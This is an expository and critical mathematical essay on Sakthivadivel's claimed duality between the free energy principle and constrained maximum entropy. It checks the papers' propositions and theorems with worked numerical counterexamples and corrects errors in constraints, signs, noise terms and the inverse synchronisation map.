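# Dalton Sakthivadivel's duality between the free energy principle and maximum entropy

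## The two principles and the claim that they are dual

The free energy principle and the principle of constrained maximum entropy are two general ways of describing a complicated system with probabilities. According to the free energy principle, a system that persists in an environment looks as if it infers the state of that environment. According to the principle of constrained maximum entropy, the best model of a system is the one that assumes the least while satisfying its constraints. In *Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics*, Sakthivadivel (2022) argued that the two principles describe the same thing.

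Dalton Sakthivadivel is a mathematician who at the time worked at Stony Brook University and the VERSES Research Lab. The work lies between probability theory and statistical physics. On a research page, Sakthivadivel describes the long-term goal as an axiomatic theory of complex systems, a field that does not yet have mathematically proven laws.

### Internal, external and blanket states

The free energy principle starts by sorting states into groups. Internal states, written µ, belong to the interior of the system. External states, η, belong to its environment. Blanket states, b, form the boundary, and all influence between inside and outside passes through them. Sakthivadivel's standing example is a stone on a beach: the temperature inside the stone is an internal state, the sunshine and the wind are external states, and the condition of the stone's surface is a blanket state. If one already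 knows the condition of the surface, learning about the weather gives no further information about the interior. In symbols,

p(µ, η | b) = p(µ | b) p(η | b),

and a boundary with this property is a Markov blanket. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, divide the blanket again, into sensory states, which the environment affects and the interior does not, and active states, for which the reverse holds. They add that the boundary lies in the space of possible states. It may coincide with a physical surface, as the wall of a cell does, but it need not.

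Sakthivadivel counts the blanket as part of the system, whereas Ramstead and colleagues call the internal and blanket states together a "particle" and reserve "system" for the particle plus its environment.

Each blanket state has an expected internal state and an expected external state. The synchronisation map, σ, takes the expected internal state to the expected external state for the same blanket state. An observer who knew σ could work out the expected weather from the expected temperature inside the stone. The map exists only if each expected internal state corresponds to a single expected external state. Ramstead and colleagues use the most likely state where Sakthivadivel uses the average, but the two are the same for a bell curve. Sakthivadivel's version of the theory also assumes a steady state, in which the probability distribution over states no longer changes, though the system's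 state still does.

### Surprisal and free energy

The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability. A state with probability one half has a surprisal of about 0.69, and a state with probability one in a thousand about 6.9. The average surprisal over all states is the Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Something that remains the same kind of thing must spend most of its time in a limited range of characteristic states, which have low surprisal. This is close to true by definition, and Sakthivadivel readily says there is a tautology at the heart of the free energy principle.

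The account of inference uses a recognition density, q(η), which is the probability distribution over external states that the internal states are taken to encode. Researchers often call q a "belief", but Ramstead and colleagues specify that they mean only a probability density and don't imply that the system holds anything to be true. A stone can have a belief in this sense, because its temperature can serve as the parameter of a distribution over the weather.

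Variational free energy compares q with the true joint distribution of external, internal and blanket states:

F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p(η, µ, b)],

where E_q is an average over external states, weighted by q. To see how F relates to surprisal, split the joint probability into p(η | µ, b) times p(µ, b). The second factor does not depend on η, so it comes out of the average:

F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p(η | µ, b)] − ln p(µ, b).

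The averaged term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they agree. The other term is the surprisal of the internal and blanket states. F is therefore at least as large as the surprisal, and the difference between them equals the divergence, which measures the error in q.

The bound is useful because surprisal is hard to compute directly. Finding p(µ, b) means summing over every possible external state, whereas F requires only q and the joint distribution. The system can lower F either by changing its internal states, which improves q, or by acting on its environment, which makes its blanket states less surprising.

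The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues proposed the free energy principle in 2006 as an account of perception in the brain, and later work extended it to physical systems in general. In its general form, it is the claim that one can describe any system that persists in an environment as if it were minimising F. The principle requires only that F decreases as the system moves, so it can apply even to a stone, which does not calculate derivatives.

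Sakthivadivel's paper sometimes uses "variational free energy" to mean the divergence alone. Without the surprisal term, the divergence is not a bound on surprisal, so a reader checking the proofs has to watch which quantity the term refers to.

### Maximum entropy

The other principle, maximum entropy, is older. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed that when one has only partial information, one should assign probabilities by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the information. Such a distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Jaynes then treated statistical mechanics as a case of this kind of inference and showed that its usual computational rules follow without any further physical argument.

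The information typically takes the form of a known average. Let J be a function of the state x, the constraint function, and suppose that its average is C. One maximises the entropy, −∫ p ln p dx, while holding the average of J at C and the total probability at 1. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition and looks for a stationary point of

−∫ p ln p dx − λ(∫ J p dx − C) − α(∫ p dx − 1).

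Varying p at each x gives −ln p − 1 − λJ − α = 0. Hence

p(x) = exp(−λJ(x)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ takes whatever value makes the average of J come out at C. With λ positive, states with high J are improbable. Ramstead and colleagues leave Z out of their formulas by convention, so when they equate surprisal with the constraint, the equation holds up to an additive constant.

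This p has the maximum entropy because a Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot be negative, which is also why F is a bound. For any other density r with the same average of J, the entropy of p minus the entropy of r equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of r from p.

Suppose, for instance, that x can be any positive number and only its mean, C, is known. Then J(x) = x, and the solution is the exponential density (1/C) exp(−x/C). With a mean of 2, its entropy is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. A uniform density from 0 to 4 has the same mean but an entropy of only 1.39, because it adds the assumption that x never exceeds 4. If x could be any real number, fixing the mean alone would put no upper bound on the entropy. Sakthivadivel uses this example too, but confuses the mean with the rate. The density printed in the paper, C exp(−Cx) in simplified notation, has mean 1/C, though this error does not affect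 the general solution.

For Jaynes, a constraint expresses what an observer knows. Sakthivadivel also interprets constraints as the conditions that make a system what it is. A flame, for example, cannot exist without a temperature above the ignition point of its fuel, a flow of oxygen and certain chemical reactions. States that violate such conditions have a high J and therefore a low probability. Sakthivadivel uses the term "constrained self-entropy" for the entropy of the distribution over a system's own states, maximised under constraints of this kind.

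This reading also removes an apparent conflict between the principles. Maximising entropy spreads probability only as widely as the constraints allow, so if they are tight, the distribution of greatest entropy is still narrow. It can therefore describe a persisting system, which keeps to a narrow range of states.

### Three meanings of "dual"

The papers use the word "dual" in three senses, which differ a good deal in how much they assert.

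The weakest is a change of sign. Minimising F is the same as maximising −F, and −F is an entropy minus an average, which is the form of a maximum entropy problem. Sakthivadivel concedes that this much is "a bit trivial". Ramstead and colleagues mention a more general version, the Legendre transform, which here exchanges a description in terms of the average C for one in terms of the multiplier λ:

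S(C) = minimum over λ of [ln Z(λ) + λC],

where S(C) is the greatest entropy compatible with the average C. For the exponential density Z is 1/λ, the minimum falls at λ = 1/C, and the formula returns 1 + ln C, as it should. In thermodynamics −ln Z, divided by λ, is the free energy, so a link of this type between entropy and free energy is textbook material. Sakthivadivel remarks that the transform would have served in the April paper too, but was largely unnecessary.

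Adjunction is a much stricter idea from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. It involves two categories and two translations between them, L and R, that run in opposite directions. L and R are adjoint when the maps from L(X) to Y correspond one to one, in a consistent way, with the maps from X to R(Y). Sakthivadivel writes that a Markov blanket encodes "a kind of adjunction" between inside and outside. To make this a theorem about the two principles, one would have to specify the two categories and the two translations, and the section of the paper that introduces the duality specifies neither. A genuine adjunction does appear later in the paper, but it is used to break σ into simpler functions. Ramstead and colleagues call their use of "dual" semi-technical and say in a footnote that they do not explicitly consider category-theoretic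 notions, but they later describe the duality as category-theoretic. It seems safest to treat the adjunction between the principles as an analogy that guided the work.

The interesting claim concerns the exchange of system and environment. The free energy principle uses q(η | µ), the distribution over external states that the system's internal states encode. Swapping µ and η gives q(µ | η), a distribution over the system's own states as seen from outside. Sakthivadivel describes the first as looking out from inside the system and the second as looking in from outside. The Markov blanket makes the swap natural because its defining equation stays the same when µ and η change places, with sensory and active states trading roles.

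Because that equation is symmetric, we can ask the same question with the two sides swapped. The sides can still differ, since a stone's interior may have a single temperature that matters, while the beach has sun, wind and tide. Showing that the answer to the swapped question has the same content as the original therefore requires a separate proof.

Sakthivadivel first changes the sign of the free energy of beliefs about the environment, which turns it into a constrained entropy of those beliefs. The exchange then turns this entropy into constrained self-entropy. Nearly all the difficulty in the argument is in this second step.

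### The motive and the papers

In an April 2022 blog post, *Agent/Environment Symmetry and Entropy/Free Energy Duality (Bayesian Mechanics I)*, Sakthivadivel explains why the translation seemed worth making. Mathematicians have proved a great deal about entropy but rather little about free energy, especially in probability theory. If the two are equivalent, one can prove a result about entropy and carry it back to free energy. Sakthivadivel compares this with dualities in physics, where every calculation on one side has a counterpart on the other. A month later, in *A Working Definition of Bayesian Mechanics (Bayesian Mechanics II)*, Sakthivadivel likened the method to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, which used a more tractable statement about elliptic curves, but disclaimed any comparison of calibre. The same post gives a slightly different history, in which an interest in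 the interplay of randomness and regularity first suggested constrained entropy, and the equivalence with free energy was "a happy accident".

The contrast between the two literatures is probably a little exaggerated. Machine learning researchers constantly use −F, which they call the "evidence lower bound", and F differs from a Kullback–Leibler divergence only by a term that does not involve q. Mathematicians have proved many theorems about that divergence. The case for the entropy side is stronger for questions about diffusion and the long-run behaviour of random systems, which are the ones Sakthivadivel wanted to answer.

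There is also a limit on what can be carried back from one principle to the other. The April post says that the equivalence covers a "simple form" of the free energy principle, which concerns states rather than whole trajectories and applies to systems that can be treated as if they were at equilibrium.

Sakthivadivel developed the work in three papers. The first, released in March 2022, was *A Constraint Geometry for Inference and Integration*, later retitled *Entropy-Maximising Diffusions Satisfy a Parallel Transport Law*. It does not concern free energy, but uses gauge theory, the geometry that physicists use for forces and fields, to describe how constraints affect a maximum entropy distribution. In *High Energy Physics and Energy-Based Learning*, Sakthivadivel (2022) traces the idea to a talk given about a year earlier, and to the puzzle that statistical inference often finds the right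 solution to a diffusion problem without solving the underlying equation. Sakthivadivel proposes that inference can do this because it works from the shape of the data, which the constraints determine.

*Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics*, which followed in April, contains the duality. Bayesian mechanics is the theory of motion that the free energy principle is supposed to yield, much as the principle of least action yields classical mechanics. The paper assumes that the free energy principle is correct and tries to state it rigorously, using the March geometry to describe how constraints shape a system's behaviour.

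*On Bayesian Mechanics* first appeared in May 2022, with eight authors, including Friston. It surveys the different forms of the free energy principle, then presents the duality to a wider audience, with more physical interpretation and fewer proofs. The paper describes itself as a conceptual companion to the technical papers and says that its section on constraints and gauge theory reviews existing results. It is a good guide to what the duality is meant to mean, but it adds no independent proof, so the mathematical case rests on the April paper.

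## Rewriting a free energy problem as a maximum entropy problem

The first step concerns only beliefs about the environment. Hold the internal state µ and the blanket state b fixed, and let the recognition density q(η) vary. Reversing the sign of the free energy gives

−F = S[q] − E_q[J(η)], with J(η) = −ln p(η, µ, b),

where S[q] is the entropy of q. In Proposition 4.1, Sakthivadivel turns this into a constrained problem: F reaches its minimum if and only if q has the greatest entropy among beliefs for which the average of J is zero.

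### The value of the constraint

Zero turns out to be the wrong value. Suppose the environment has three possible states and that, for the given µ and b, their joint probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. (This example and the other numerical checks below are not in Sakthivadivel's paper, but a pocket calculator is enough to repeat them.) The three numbers add up to 0.35, which is p(µ, b), and dividing each by 0.35 gives the posterior, the probabilities of the external states once µ and b are known. Here is how it compares with three other beliefs:

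| Belief | λ | Average J | Entropy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior (0.571, 0.286, 0.143) | 1 | 2.006 | 0.956 | 1.050 |
| (0.714, 0, 0.286) | none | 2.006 | 0.598 | 1.407 |
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0 | 2.303 | 1.099 | 1.204 |
| (0.762, 0.190, 0.048) | 2 | 1.807 | 0.668 | 1.139 |

The posterior has the lowest F, which equals the surprisal, −ln 0.35. The second belief has the same average J, but its entropy is lower by 0.357, so its F is higher by 0.357.

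So the posterior is the maximum entropy distribution only if we fix the average of J at 2.006. The general solution, exp(−λJ)/Z, is here proportional to the joint probability raised to the power λ, so it equals the posterior only when λ = 1. Fixing the average at 2.303 gives a uniform belief, and fixing it at 1.807 gives a belief that is too confident. An average of zero is impossible because J is at least 1.609 for all three states.

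If η is continuous, its density can exceed 1, so J can be negative and its average might be zero. But whether the average is zero depends on the units, because measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100 to J everywhere.

Presumably the constraint value is zero so that the constrained expression equals −F when λ = 1. The zero isn't needed, because with λ = 1 any other value would change the expression only by a constant, which does not move the maximum. The corrected proposition is that the posterior maximises S[q] − E_q[J] and also has the greatest entropy of all beliefs with the same average J.

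Sakthivadivel warns that this first version is only heuristic, because it compares a distribution over η alone with a joint distribution over η, µ and b. The paper's solution, exp(−J), is the joint probability itself, which in the example sums to 0.35, not 1. Proposition 4.2 is meant to repair this by using the conditional probability, J(η) = −ln p(η | µ, b), and requiring the average of J to equal the surprisal −ln p(µ, b), which means that external states must on average be as informative as blanket states.

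The new J is an improvement, but the constraint value is still wrong. In the example, the posterior's average of the new J is its own entropy, 0.956, but the proposition requires 1.050. Imposing 1.050 gives λ = 0.655 and the belief (0.491, 0.312, 0.198), which is not the posterior. There is also a sign error, because negating the printed expression gives the divergence minus the surprisal, while F is the divergence plus the surprisal. Neither problem affects the version with λ fixed at 1.

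### How much the first step establishes

The corrected step is sound but adds little, because the constraint function J is defined using the logarithm of the probabilities that the belief should recover. If J is a distribution's own surprisal, that distribution has the greatest entropy among all those with the same average of J. A physicist who fixes the average energy of a gas has independent information about the gas, but someone who knows the right average of J has already found the posterior, or something close to it.

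Sakthivadivel was therefore right to concede that the step is nearly trivial, and the paper credits Gottwald and Braun (2020) with deriving free energy from constraints on belief updating. Their paper, *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, distinguishes two notions of free energy in models of intelligent agents. One comes from a trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty, based on maximum entropy. The other measures how far beliefs and policies depart from a reference model. The distinction matters despite the similar algebra because, as the example shows, λ can take any value in a trade-off, but only λ = 1 gives Bayesian inference.

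Theorem 4.1 connects beliefs to internal states through the synchronisation map, σ, whose output becomes the centre of the recognition density. If the density also has the right shape, the divergence is zero and F equals the surprisal. Sakthivadivel concludes that internal states on average perform approximate Bayesian inference.

The condition on shape is needed because σ supplies only the mean. Something else must determine the variance. If the true distribution of the external state is normal with variance 1, a normal recognition density with the correct mean but a variance of 4 still has a divergence of 0.81 from it.

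The proof of Theorem 4.1 also uses a lemma that the divergence alone is an upper bound on both F and the surprisal. The second belief in the table is a counterexample, with a divergence of 0.357, an F of 1.407 and a surprisal of 1.050. The theorem does not need the lemma, because F itself is an upper bound on the surprisal.

### The synchronisation map and its inverse

The second step exchanges system and environment, which requires inverting σ. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) shows that σ exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. To construct σ, one starts from an expected internal state, finds a blanket state that produces it, and takes the expected external state for that blanket state.

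Suppose the expected internal state is 2b and the expected external state is 3b. If the expected internal state is 4, then b = 2 and the expected external state is 6. σ multiplies the expected internal state by 1.5 to give the expected external state, and its inverse divides by 1.5 to go back.

Suppose instead that the expected internal state is b². Both b = 2 and b = −2 give 4, but the expected external states are 6 and −6. No function can map 4 to both, so σ does not exist. Yet b can still be a Markov blanket, because µ and η can still be independent given b. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) therefore make too strong a claim in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* when they write that σ exists whenever there is a Markov blanket.

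The reverse map does exist in this case. An expected external state x means that b = x/3, so the expected internal state is x²/9, which takes both 6 and −6 to 4. The exchange of system and environment uses only this reverse map. The exchange could therefore be available for a system whose internal states are too coarse to identify the state of the environment. It could also be unavailable for a system whose internal states do identify it, for example if the internal expectation is 2b and the external one is b². Translating in both directions requires both maps, which means a one-to-one correspondence between expected internal and expected external states.

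Sakthivadivel acknowledges that Theorem 4.2 fails if σ is not one-to-one, but his condition for σ to be one-to-one is too strict. Under Lemma 4.3, σ is one-to-one only if different blanket states always have different expected internal states and different expected external states. But if the expected internal state is b² and the expected external state is 3b², then b = 2 and b = −2 have the same expected states, and σ is still one-to-one because it multiplies by 3. Da Costa and colleagues allow for such cases, and give the example of many slightly different retinal images that lead to the same signal in the visual cortex.

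In the May 2022 blog post, Sakthivadivel says the conditions for inverting σ are very generic and hold "almost always". Da Costa and colleagues give some support for this in the Gaussian case, where σ exists with probability 1 for randomly chosen coefficients linking internal and blanket states, as long as the blanket has no more dimensions than the interior. By symmetry, the reverse map needs a blanket with no more dimensions than the environment. When the blanket has more dimensions than the interior, information can be lost. For example, if sun and wind affect a stone's surface in separate ways but the stone has only one internal temperature, strong sun with strong wind may give the same temperature as weak sun with no wind. In that case, σ does not exist.

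### What the adjunction does

Lemma 4.3 also contains the only adjunction that the argument works out, the tensor-hom adjunction, which programmers know as currying. A function of two inputs, f(x, y), contains the same information as a function that takes x alone and returns a function of y. Sakthivadivel applies this to the sets of functions between internal, blanket and external states, and obtains σ as a map from the expected internal state to the blanket state, followed by a map from the blanket state to the expected external state.

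This is correct, but it doesn't relate the two principles, and composing two functions doesn't require category theory. A later theorem refers to "the adjunction defined in Theorem 4.2", but neither the statement nor the proof of Theorem 4.2 defines one.

### From beliefs to self-entropy

Part of the exchange between system and environment follows immediately, because the derivation in the first step does not depend on η being external and µ internal. Swapping them shows that p(µ | η, b) has the greatest entropy among distributions over internal states with the same average of −ln p(µ, η, b). Because b is a Markov blanket, p(µ | η, b) equals p(µ | b). This result does not require σ, but J is again the logarithm of the distribution being derived.

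Theorem 4.2 is meant to supply a more informative constraint, one that comes from the environment. The expected internal state must equal σ⁻¹(η̂_b), where η̂_b is the expected external state for blanket state b. Sakthivadivel first argues informally that an internal state satisfying this constraint models the environment, that such a state allows the system to stay organised, and that it is by definition characteristic of the system. The formal claim is that the distribution over internal states maximises constrained self-entropy if and only if its average surprisal equals σ⁻¹(η̂).

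To prove it, Sakthivadivel fixes a blanket state and maximises the entropy of q(µ | η_b) with the mean held at σ⁻¹(η̂_b). (The printed constraint takes the mean under p, which would not restrict q, but the intended mean is clearly the one under q.) The solution is an exponential density. Sakthivadivel then asserts that the density's average surprisal equals its mean, because the mean is a sufficient statistic for an exponential density.

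That equation is false in general. Average surprisal is entropy, which for an exponential density with mean m is 1 + ln m. This equals m only when m = 1. When m = 10, the average surprisal is 3.303. Sufficiency does not justify the equation, because it means only that the sample mean contains all the sample's information about m. The equation may have come from setting λ to 1 and dropping the normalising constant, which would make the surprisal equal to µ.

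Units give another reason to doubt the equation. Average surprisal is the logarithm of a probability density, while σ⁻¹(η̂) might be a temperature. Converting a stone's temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes 30 degrees to 86, but adds only ln 1.8, or 0.59, to its average surprisal. No single scale can make the mean equal 1 both by day and by night, because the stone's expected temperature differs between the two.

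The converse is true on the half-line, where µ can be any positive number, but it applies to exactly one density. No density on the half-line with mean m has an entropy above 1 + ln m, and 1 + ln m never exceeds m. If the average surprisal equals the mean, the density must therefore be exponential with mean 1. On the whole line, the converse is false. A normal density with variance 1 has an average surprisal of 1.419 whatever its mean, so it satisfies the condition when its mean is also 1.419. But no density on the whole line has the greatest entropy when only the mean is fixed.

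### The version that survives

There is a correct theorem close to the one in the paper. On a half-line, a density maximises entropy for a fixed mean exactly when its surprisal is a linear function of the state plus a constant:

−ln p(µ | b) = aµ + c, with a > 0.

Setting J(µ) = µ in the general maximum entropy solution gives one direction. For the other, the average of −ln p under any density depends only on that density's mean, so it is the same for every density with the same mean as p. The earlier argument from the Kullback–Leibler divergence then shows that no such density has more entropy than p. If σ is invertible, the mean is σ⁻¹(η̂_b), so the environment's expected state fixes the constraint on the system. The surprisal identifies a maximum entropy density through its *form*, not its average value.

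Exponential densities are an awkward model for most systems, though, because their most likely state is always zero. Sakthivadivel remarks that one could instead constrain the distance from the intended mean to get a bell curve, which seems better. If the average of (µ − σ⁻¹(η̂_b))² is fixed at v, the density with the greatest entropy is normal, with mean σ⁻¹(η̂_b) and variance v. In the earlier example, with b = 2, the expected external state is 6, which σ⁻¹ maps to 4, so the internal state is normally distributed around 4. This matches the Gaussian systems for which Da Costa and colleagues constructed σ, where p(µ | b) is normal with the same variance for every b. For these systems the exchange works, provided σ is invertible and v is known.

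The proviso about v limits the duality, because σ maps a mean on one side to a mean on the other but does not determine variances. Two systems can have the same σ and the same environment while the internal state of one stays within a narrow range and that of the other varies widely. We could not tell which of the two a system was, even if we knew all of its beliefs about its environment. We therefore have to specify the variance of the internal state separately, as part of the definition of the system. This matters because how narrowly a system keeps to its characteristic states is a large part of what constrained self-entropy is supposed to describe.

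### Averaging over blanket states

The results so far hold for one blanket state at a time. Sakthivadivel also wants a result for the whole system, and prepares for it with Lemma 4.4, which states that σ maps the overall average internal state to the overall average external state. This is true when the expected states are linear functions of b, as they are in the Gaussian setting of *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* and of *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a later treatment of the same theory. It can fail otherwise. For example, let b be 0 or 2 with equal probability, and let the expected internal state be b and the expected external state be b³, so that σ cubes its input. The average internal state is 1, which σ maps to 1, but the average external state is 4.

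Sakthivadivel anticipates this objection and replies that one can still define a map from one overall average to the other. That is true, but the map has only one input and one output, so it amounts to a pair of numbers.

The proof of Theorem 4.2 then moves to the overall distribution on the grounds that averaging preserves identities, but averaging does not preserve maximum entropy. Suppose a stone's internal state is exponential with mean 1 at night and mean 3 by day, each for half the time. The overall mean is 2 and the average square is 10. An exponential density with mean 2 has an average square of 8, so the mixture is not exponential and has less than the maximum entropy for its mean. In the linear Gaussian case, the overall distribution stays normal if b is also normal, but its variance is larger than v because it includes the variation between blanket states.

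### Later versions

Later papers keep the duality. Ramstead and colleagues conclude the published version of *On Bayesian Mechanics* by restating that the free energy principle for states is dual to constrained maximum entropy. The June 2025 revision of *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* deals more closely with the proof. In it, Ramstead and colleagues add the divergence to the surprisal and obtain the correct upper bound, which removes the confusion in Lemma 4.2. They also cite Lemmas 4.2 and 4.3 of the April paper in support, without mentioning a correction to either.

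## Expressing the constraints as a geometry and a diffusion

A maximum entropy calculation takes the constraint function J and returns a whole distribution at once. In *A Constraint Geometry for Inference and Integration* (March 2022), Sakthivadivel recovered the same distribution step by step, treating J as a rule for how probability changes between neighbouring states. The April paper uses this rule to describe how a system moves.

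### Carrying probability from state to state

We can give each state x a number line containing all the values that the density p could take there. Mathematicians call the collection of lines a fibre bundle and each line a fibre. Picking one value from each fibre gives a section, so a probability density is a section.

The fibres are separate copies of the number line, so comparing values over different states requires a rule. A connection provides one by specifying how a value must change as one moves to a neighbouring state. Applying this rule along a whole path is called parallel transport. The definition in nLab's *parallel transport*, an entry in a collaborative mathematics wiki, also requires that transport from A to B and then from B to C have the same effect as transport along the combined path.

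Under the simplest connection, values stay the same, and only a uniform density obeys it everywhere. Sakthivadivel's connection makes p fall where J rises:

∇p = −p∇J,

where ∇ stands for the rate of change in each direction. If J rises by 0.01 over a short step, p falls by about 1%. The gauge field is the quantity that expresses the connection on the state space, and here it is ∇J. A state space with a connection of this kind is what Sakthivadivel means by a constraint geometry.

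Dividing both sides by p gives ∇ln p = −∇J, which integrates to

−ln p − J = constant.

This is the condition for maximum entropy, with the multiplier λ absorbed into J. A density therefore obeys the transport equation exactly when it solves the maximum entropy problem for that J and λ. This equivalence is the central result of the March paper. Sakthivadivel sets the constant to zero, which leaves out the normalising constant Z.

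If J = x²/2, moving from x = 0 to x = 1 raises J by 0.5, so transport multiplies p by exp(−0.5), and p(1)/p(0) = 0.607. Moving from x = 1 to x = 2 raises J by another 1.5 and multiplies p by 0.223, so p(2)/p(0) = 0.135. The standard normal density has these same ratios, and it has the greatest entropy of all densities for which x²/2 averages 0.5.

In the blog post on the March paper, Sakthivadivel remarks that this method finds the shape of the density with "no integrals necessary". This is true for ratios, but finding λ, or finding that p(0) is 0.399, requires integrating over all states. If the observer knows that x²/2 averages 2 instead of 0.5, the right connection uses J/4, and p(1)/p(0) becomes 0.882. The transport equation does not supply the factor of one quarter. Statisticians have long known that ratios are easier to get than probabilities, and the Metropolis algorithm, which dates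 from 1953, samples from a distribution using only such ratios.

### The constraint as a potential

Theorem 4.3 connects J to the motion of a particle. Let the particle drift downhill in a landscape V, called a potential, while noise pushes it about:

dX = −∇V dt + s dW.

Here W is a Wiener process, the standard model of continuous random jitter, and s is the strength of the noise. If we release many such particles, their density changes according to the Fokker–Planck equation,

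∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇V + (s²/2)∇p).

The expression in brackets is the net flow of probability with its sign reversed. When the particles have settled down there is no net flow, so

∇p = −(2/s²) p∇V.

This is the transport equation again, with J = 2V/s². The steady state is therefore proportional to exp(−2V/s²), or to exp(−V) when s = √2.

Sakthivadivel states the result as exp(−V) but writes the noise as dW, which means s = 1 and gives exp(−2V). For V = x²/2, the particles would then have a variance of 0.5, not 1. The Fokker–Planck equation in the April paper is also wrong for p. It correctly describes the ratio of p to exp(−V), which settles to a constant. Neither error affects the theorem that the constraint and the potential are the same function up to a factor. A later paper, *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), connects the free energy principle to integrated information theory,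 a theory of consciousness. It uses the usual noise term, √(2D) dW, where D measures the rate of diffusion. Setting D = 1 gives the √2 needed for exp(−V).

The factor matters if we want to infer the potential from the density. Doubling both V and s² leaves the density unchanged but makes the diffusion run twice as fast.

The proof of the theorem treats the diffusion as a climb towards greater constrained entropy. With a sign corrected, this is true, and it gives the transport equation a more useful meaning than the bare algebra does. For s = √2, the entropy of p minus the average of V rises at a rate equal to the average of

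|∇ln p + ∇V|².

The quantity inside the bars is zero exactly when p obeys the transport equation, so the rate measures how far p is from obeying it. Sakthivadivel derives the same rate in Proposition 4.3 and identifies it with the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sharply a distribution varies.

For example, if V = x²/2 and the particles start in a bell curve with variance 4, they settle to a variance of 1. Their entropy falls by 0.69, but the average of V falls by 1.5, so the entropy minus the average of V rises by 0.81. The diffusion evidently holds λ fixed and lets the average of J change, as in the version of the free energy problem retained earlier, rather than increasing the entropy while holding that average at a known value C.

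### Motion along and across the contours

The density stays the same as long as each small region gains as much probability as it loses, so in two or more dimensions probability can circulate even in a steady state. Sakthivadivel's blog post obtains the transport equation by integrating an equation that it identifies with the steady Fokker–Planck equation. This gives the right answer for a particle whose only drift is down V, but in general it omits the circulation.

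The free energy literature keeps the circulation as a separate term. Ramstead and colleagues write the average motion of a system at steady state as

f = (Q − Γ)∇J − Λ,

where J is now the surprisal. The matrix Γ, which describes the noise, produces the dissipative part, −Γ∇J, which moves the system towards more probable states. Q is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that it changes sign when one swaps its rows and columns. It turns the gradient of J through a right angle, so that the motion follows contours of equal probability. That part is the solenoidal flow. Λ is a correction for any variation in Q and Γ from place to place.

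Consider two dimensions, with J = (x² + y²)/2 and noise √2 in each direction. The contours are circles around the origin. Set Γ to the identity matrix and add a rotation at speed ω:

f = (−x + ωy, −y − ωx).

The rotation changes the density at the rate −ω(y ∂p/∂x − x ∂p/∂y). For p proportional to exp(−J), the two derivatives are −xp and −yp, so the bracket is −xyp + xyp, which is zero. The density is therefore the same round bell curve for any value of ω, even if ω varies with the distance from the origin.

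The density therefore cannot determine the flow. A film of the system looks statistically the same forwards and backwards if ω is zero, but its direction is obvious if ω is 1,000. Sakthivadivel concedes that the speed of the motion along the contours is arbitrary, that the split into two kinds of flow is not unique, and that the steady state does not determine unique forms for the flows. Sakthivadivel treats any preferred direction of circulation as extra physical data.

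This concession limits Corollary 6.1, which says that a solenoidal flow exists. Since ω = 0 is allowed, what follows from the density is only that such a flow is possible. In one dimension it isn't even possible. The contours of x²/2 are pairs of points, such as −1 and 1, and a particle cannot move along a contour that consists of two separate points. A stone with a single internal temperature has no room for circulation, however loosely we constrain it. (The equation in the corollary is also misprinted. It equates ∂p/∂x with −∂ln p/∂x, when the correct expression is p ∂ln p/∂x.)

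Sakthivadivel suggests that one might recover the matrix Q by restoring λ and choosing its value to match physical data, but leaves a worked example for future work. This could not work in the rotating example, because λ sets the variance, which is 1/λ in each direction, but does not determine the rotation speed.

Sakthivadivel and Ramstead and colleagues call motion along the contours "horizontal" and motion across them "vertical", and link these to the solenoidal and dissipative flows. These terms can mislead, because in the usual language of fibre bundles, horizontal motion obeys the connection, while vertical motion changes the value over a state without leaving that state. The maximum entropy density obeys the connection along every path, so going from x = 0 to x = 1 while p falls from 0.399 to 0.242 is horizontal in the usual sense, although it crosses contours. The distinction between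 moving along and across contours is valid, but it comes from the slope of J and doesn't require a connection.

### Local ergodicity and the attractor

The free energy principle also requires a region of characteristic states to which the system keeps returning. Sakthivadivel tries to construct this region from the constraints, using ergodicity. A system is ergodic if, in the long run, the share of time it spends in any region equals the probability of that region. It is locally ergodic, in Sakthivadivel's sense, if this holds within some set A of "system-like" states and the states outside A have probability zero.

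Theorem 4.5 treats local ergodicity and minimal free energy as equivalent, provided the system visits all of its system-like states. The proof strengthens the constraints until the states outside A have zero probability. Sakthivadivel compares this to a lariat tightening around A.

A finite J never confines the system to A completely, because exp(−J) is never zero. For J = x²/2, the probability of being more than 3 away from the origin is 0.0027. Multiplying J by 100 reduces this to about 10⁻¹⁹⁷, but also squeezes the distribution inside A to a tenth of its width. To make the probability outside A exactly zero without distorting the distribution inside, J has to be infinite outside A, like a hard wall. Sakthivadivel proposes a wall of this kind for a stone, with a cut-off at its melting point. Real stones can melt, so putting a wall there means deciding to stop counting the object as a stone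 beyond that point. Sakthivadivel acknowledges this, and says that local ergodicity is better understood as a definition of what it is to be the system, and that where the constraints are weaker, the modeller has to choose a "semi-arbitrary" cut-off.

The proviso about visiting every state is needed because a maximum entropy density can be steady without the system being ergodic. If we remove the noise and the downhill drift from the rotating example, leaving only the rotation, the round bell curve is still a steady state. But each particle stays on its own circle forever, and the share of time it spends near the origin depends entirely on where it started. The same example counts against the second part of Theorem 6.1, which treats occupying A with the right probabilities as equivalent to exploring A "in parallel fashion", that is, along the contours. A particle moving along a contour explores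 only that contour and can reach the others only through noise or drift.

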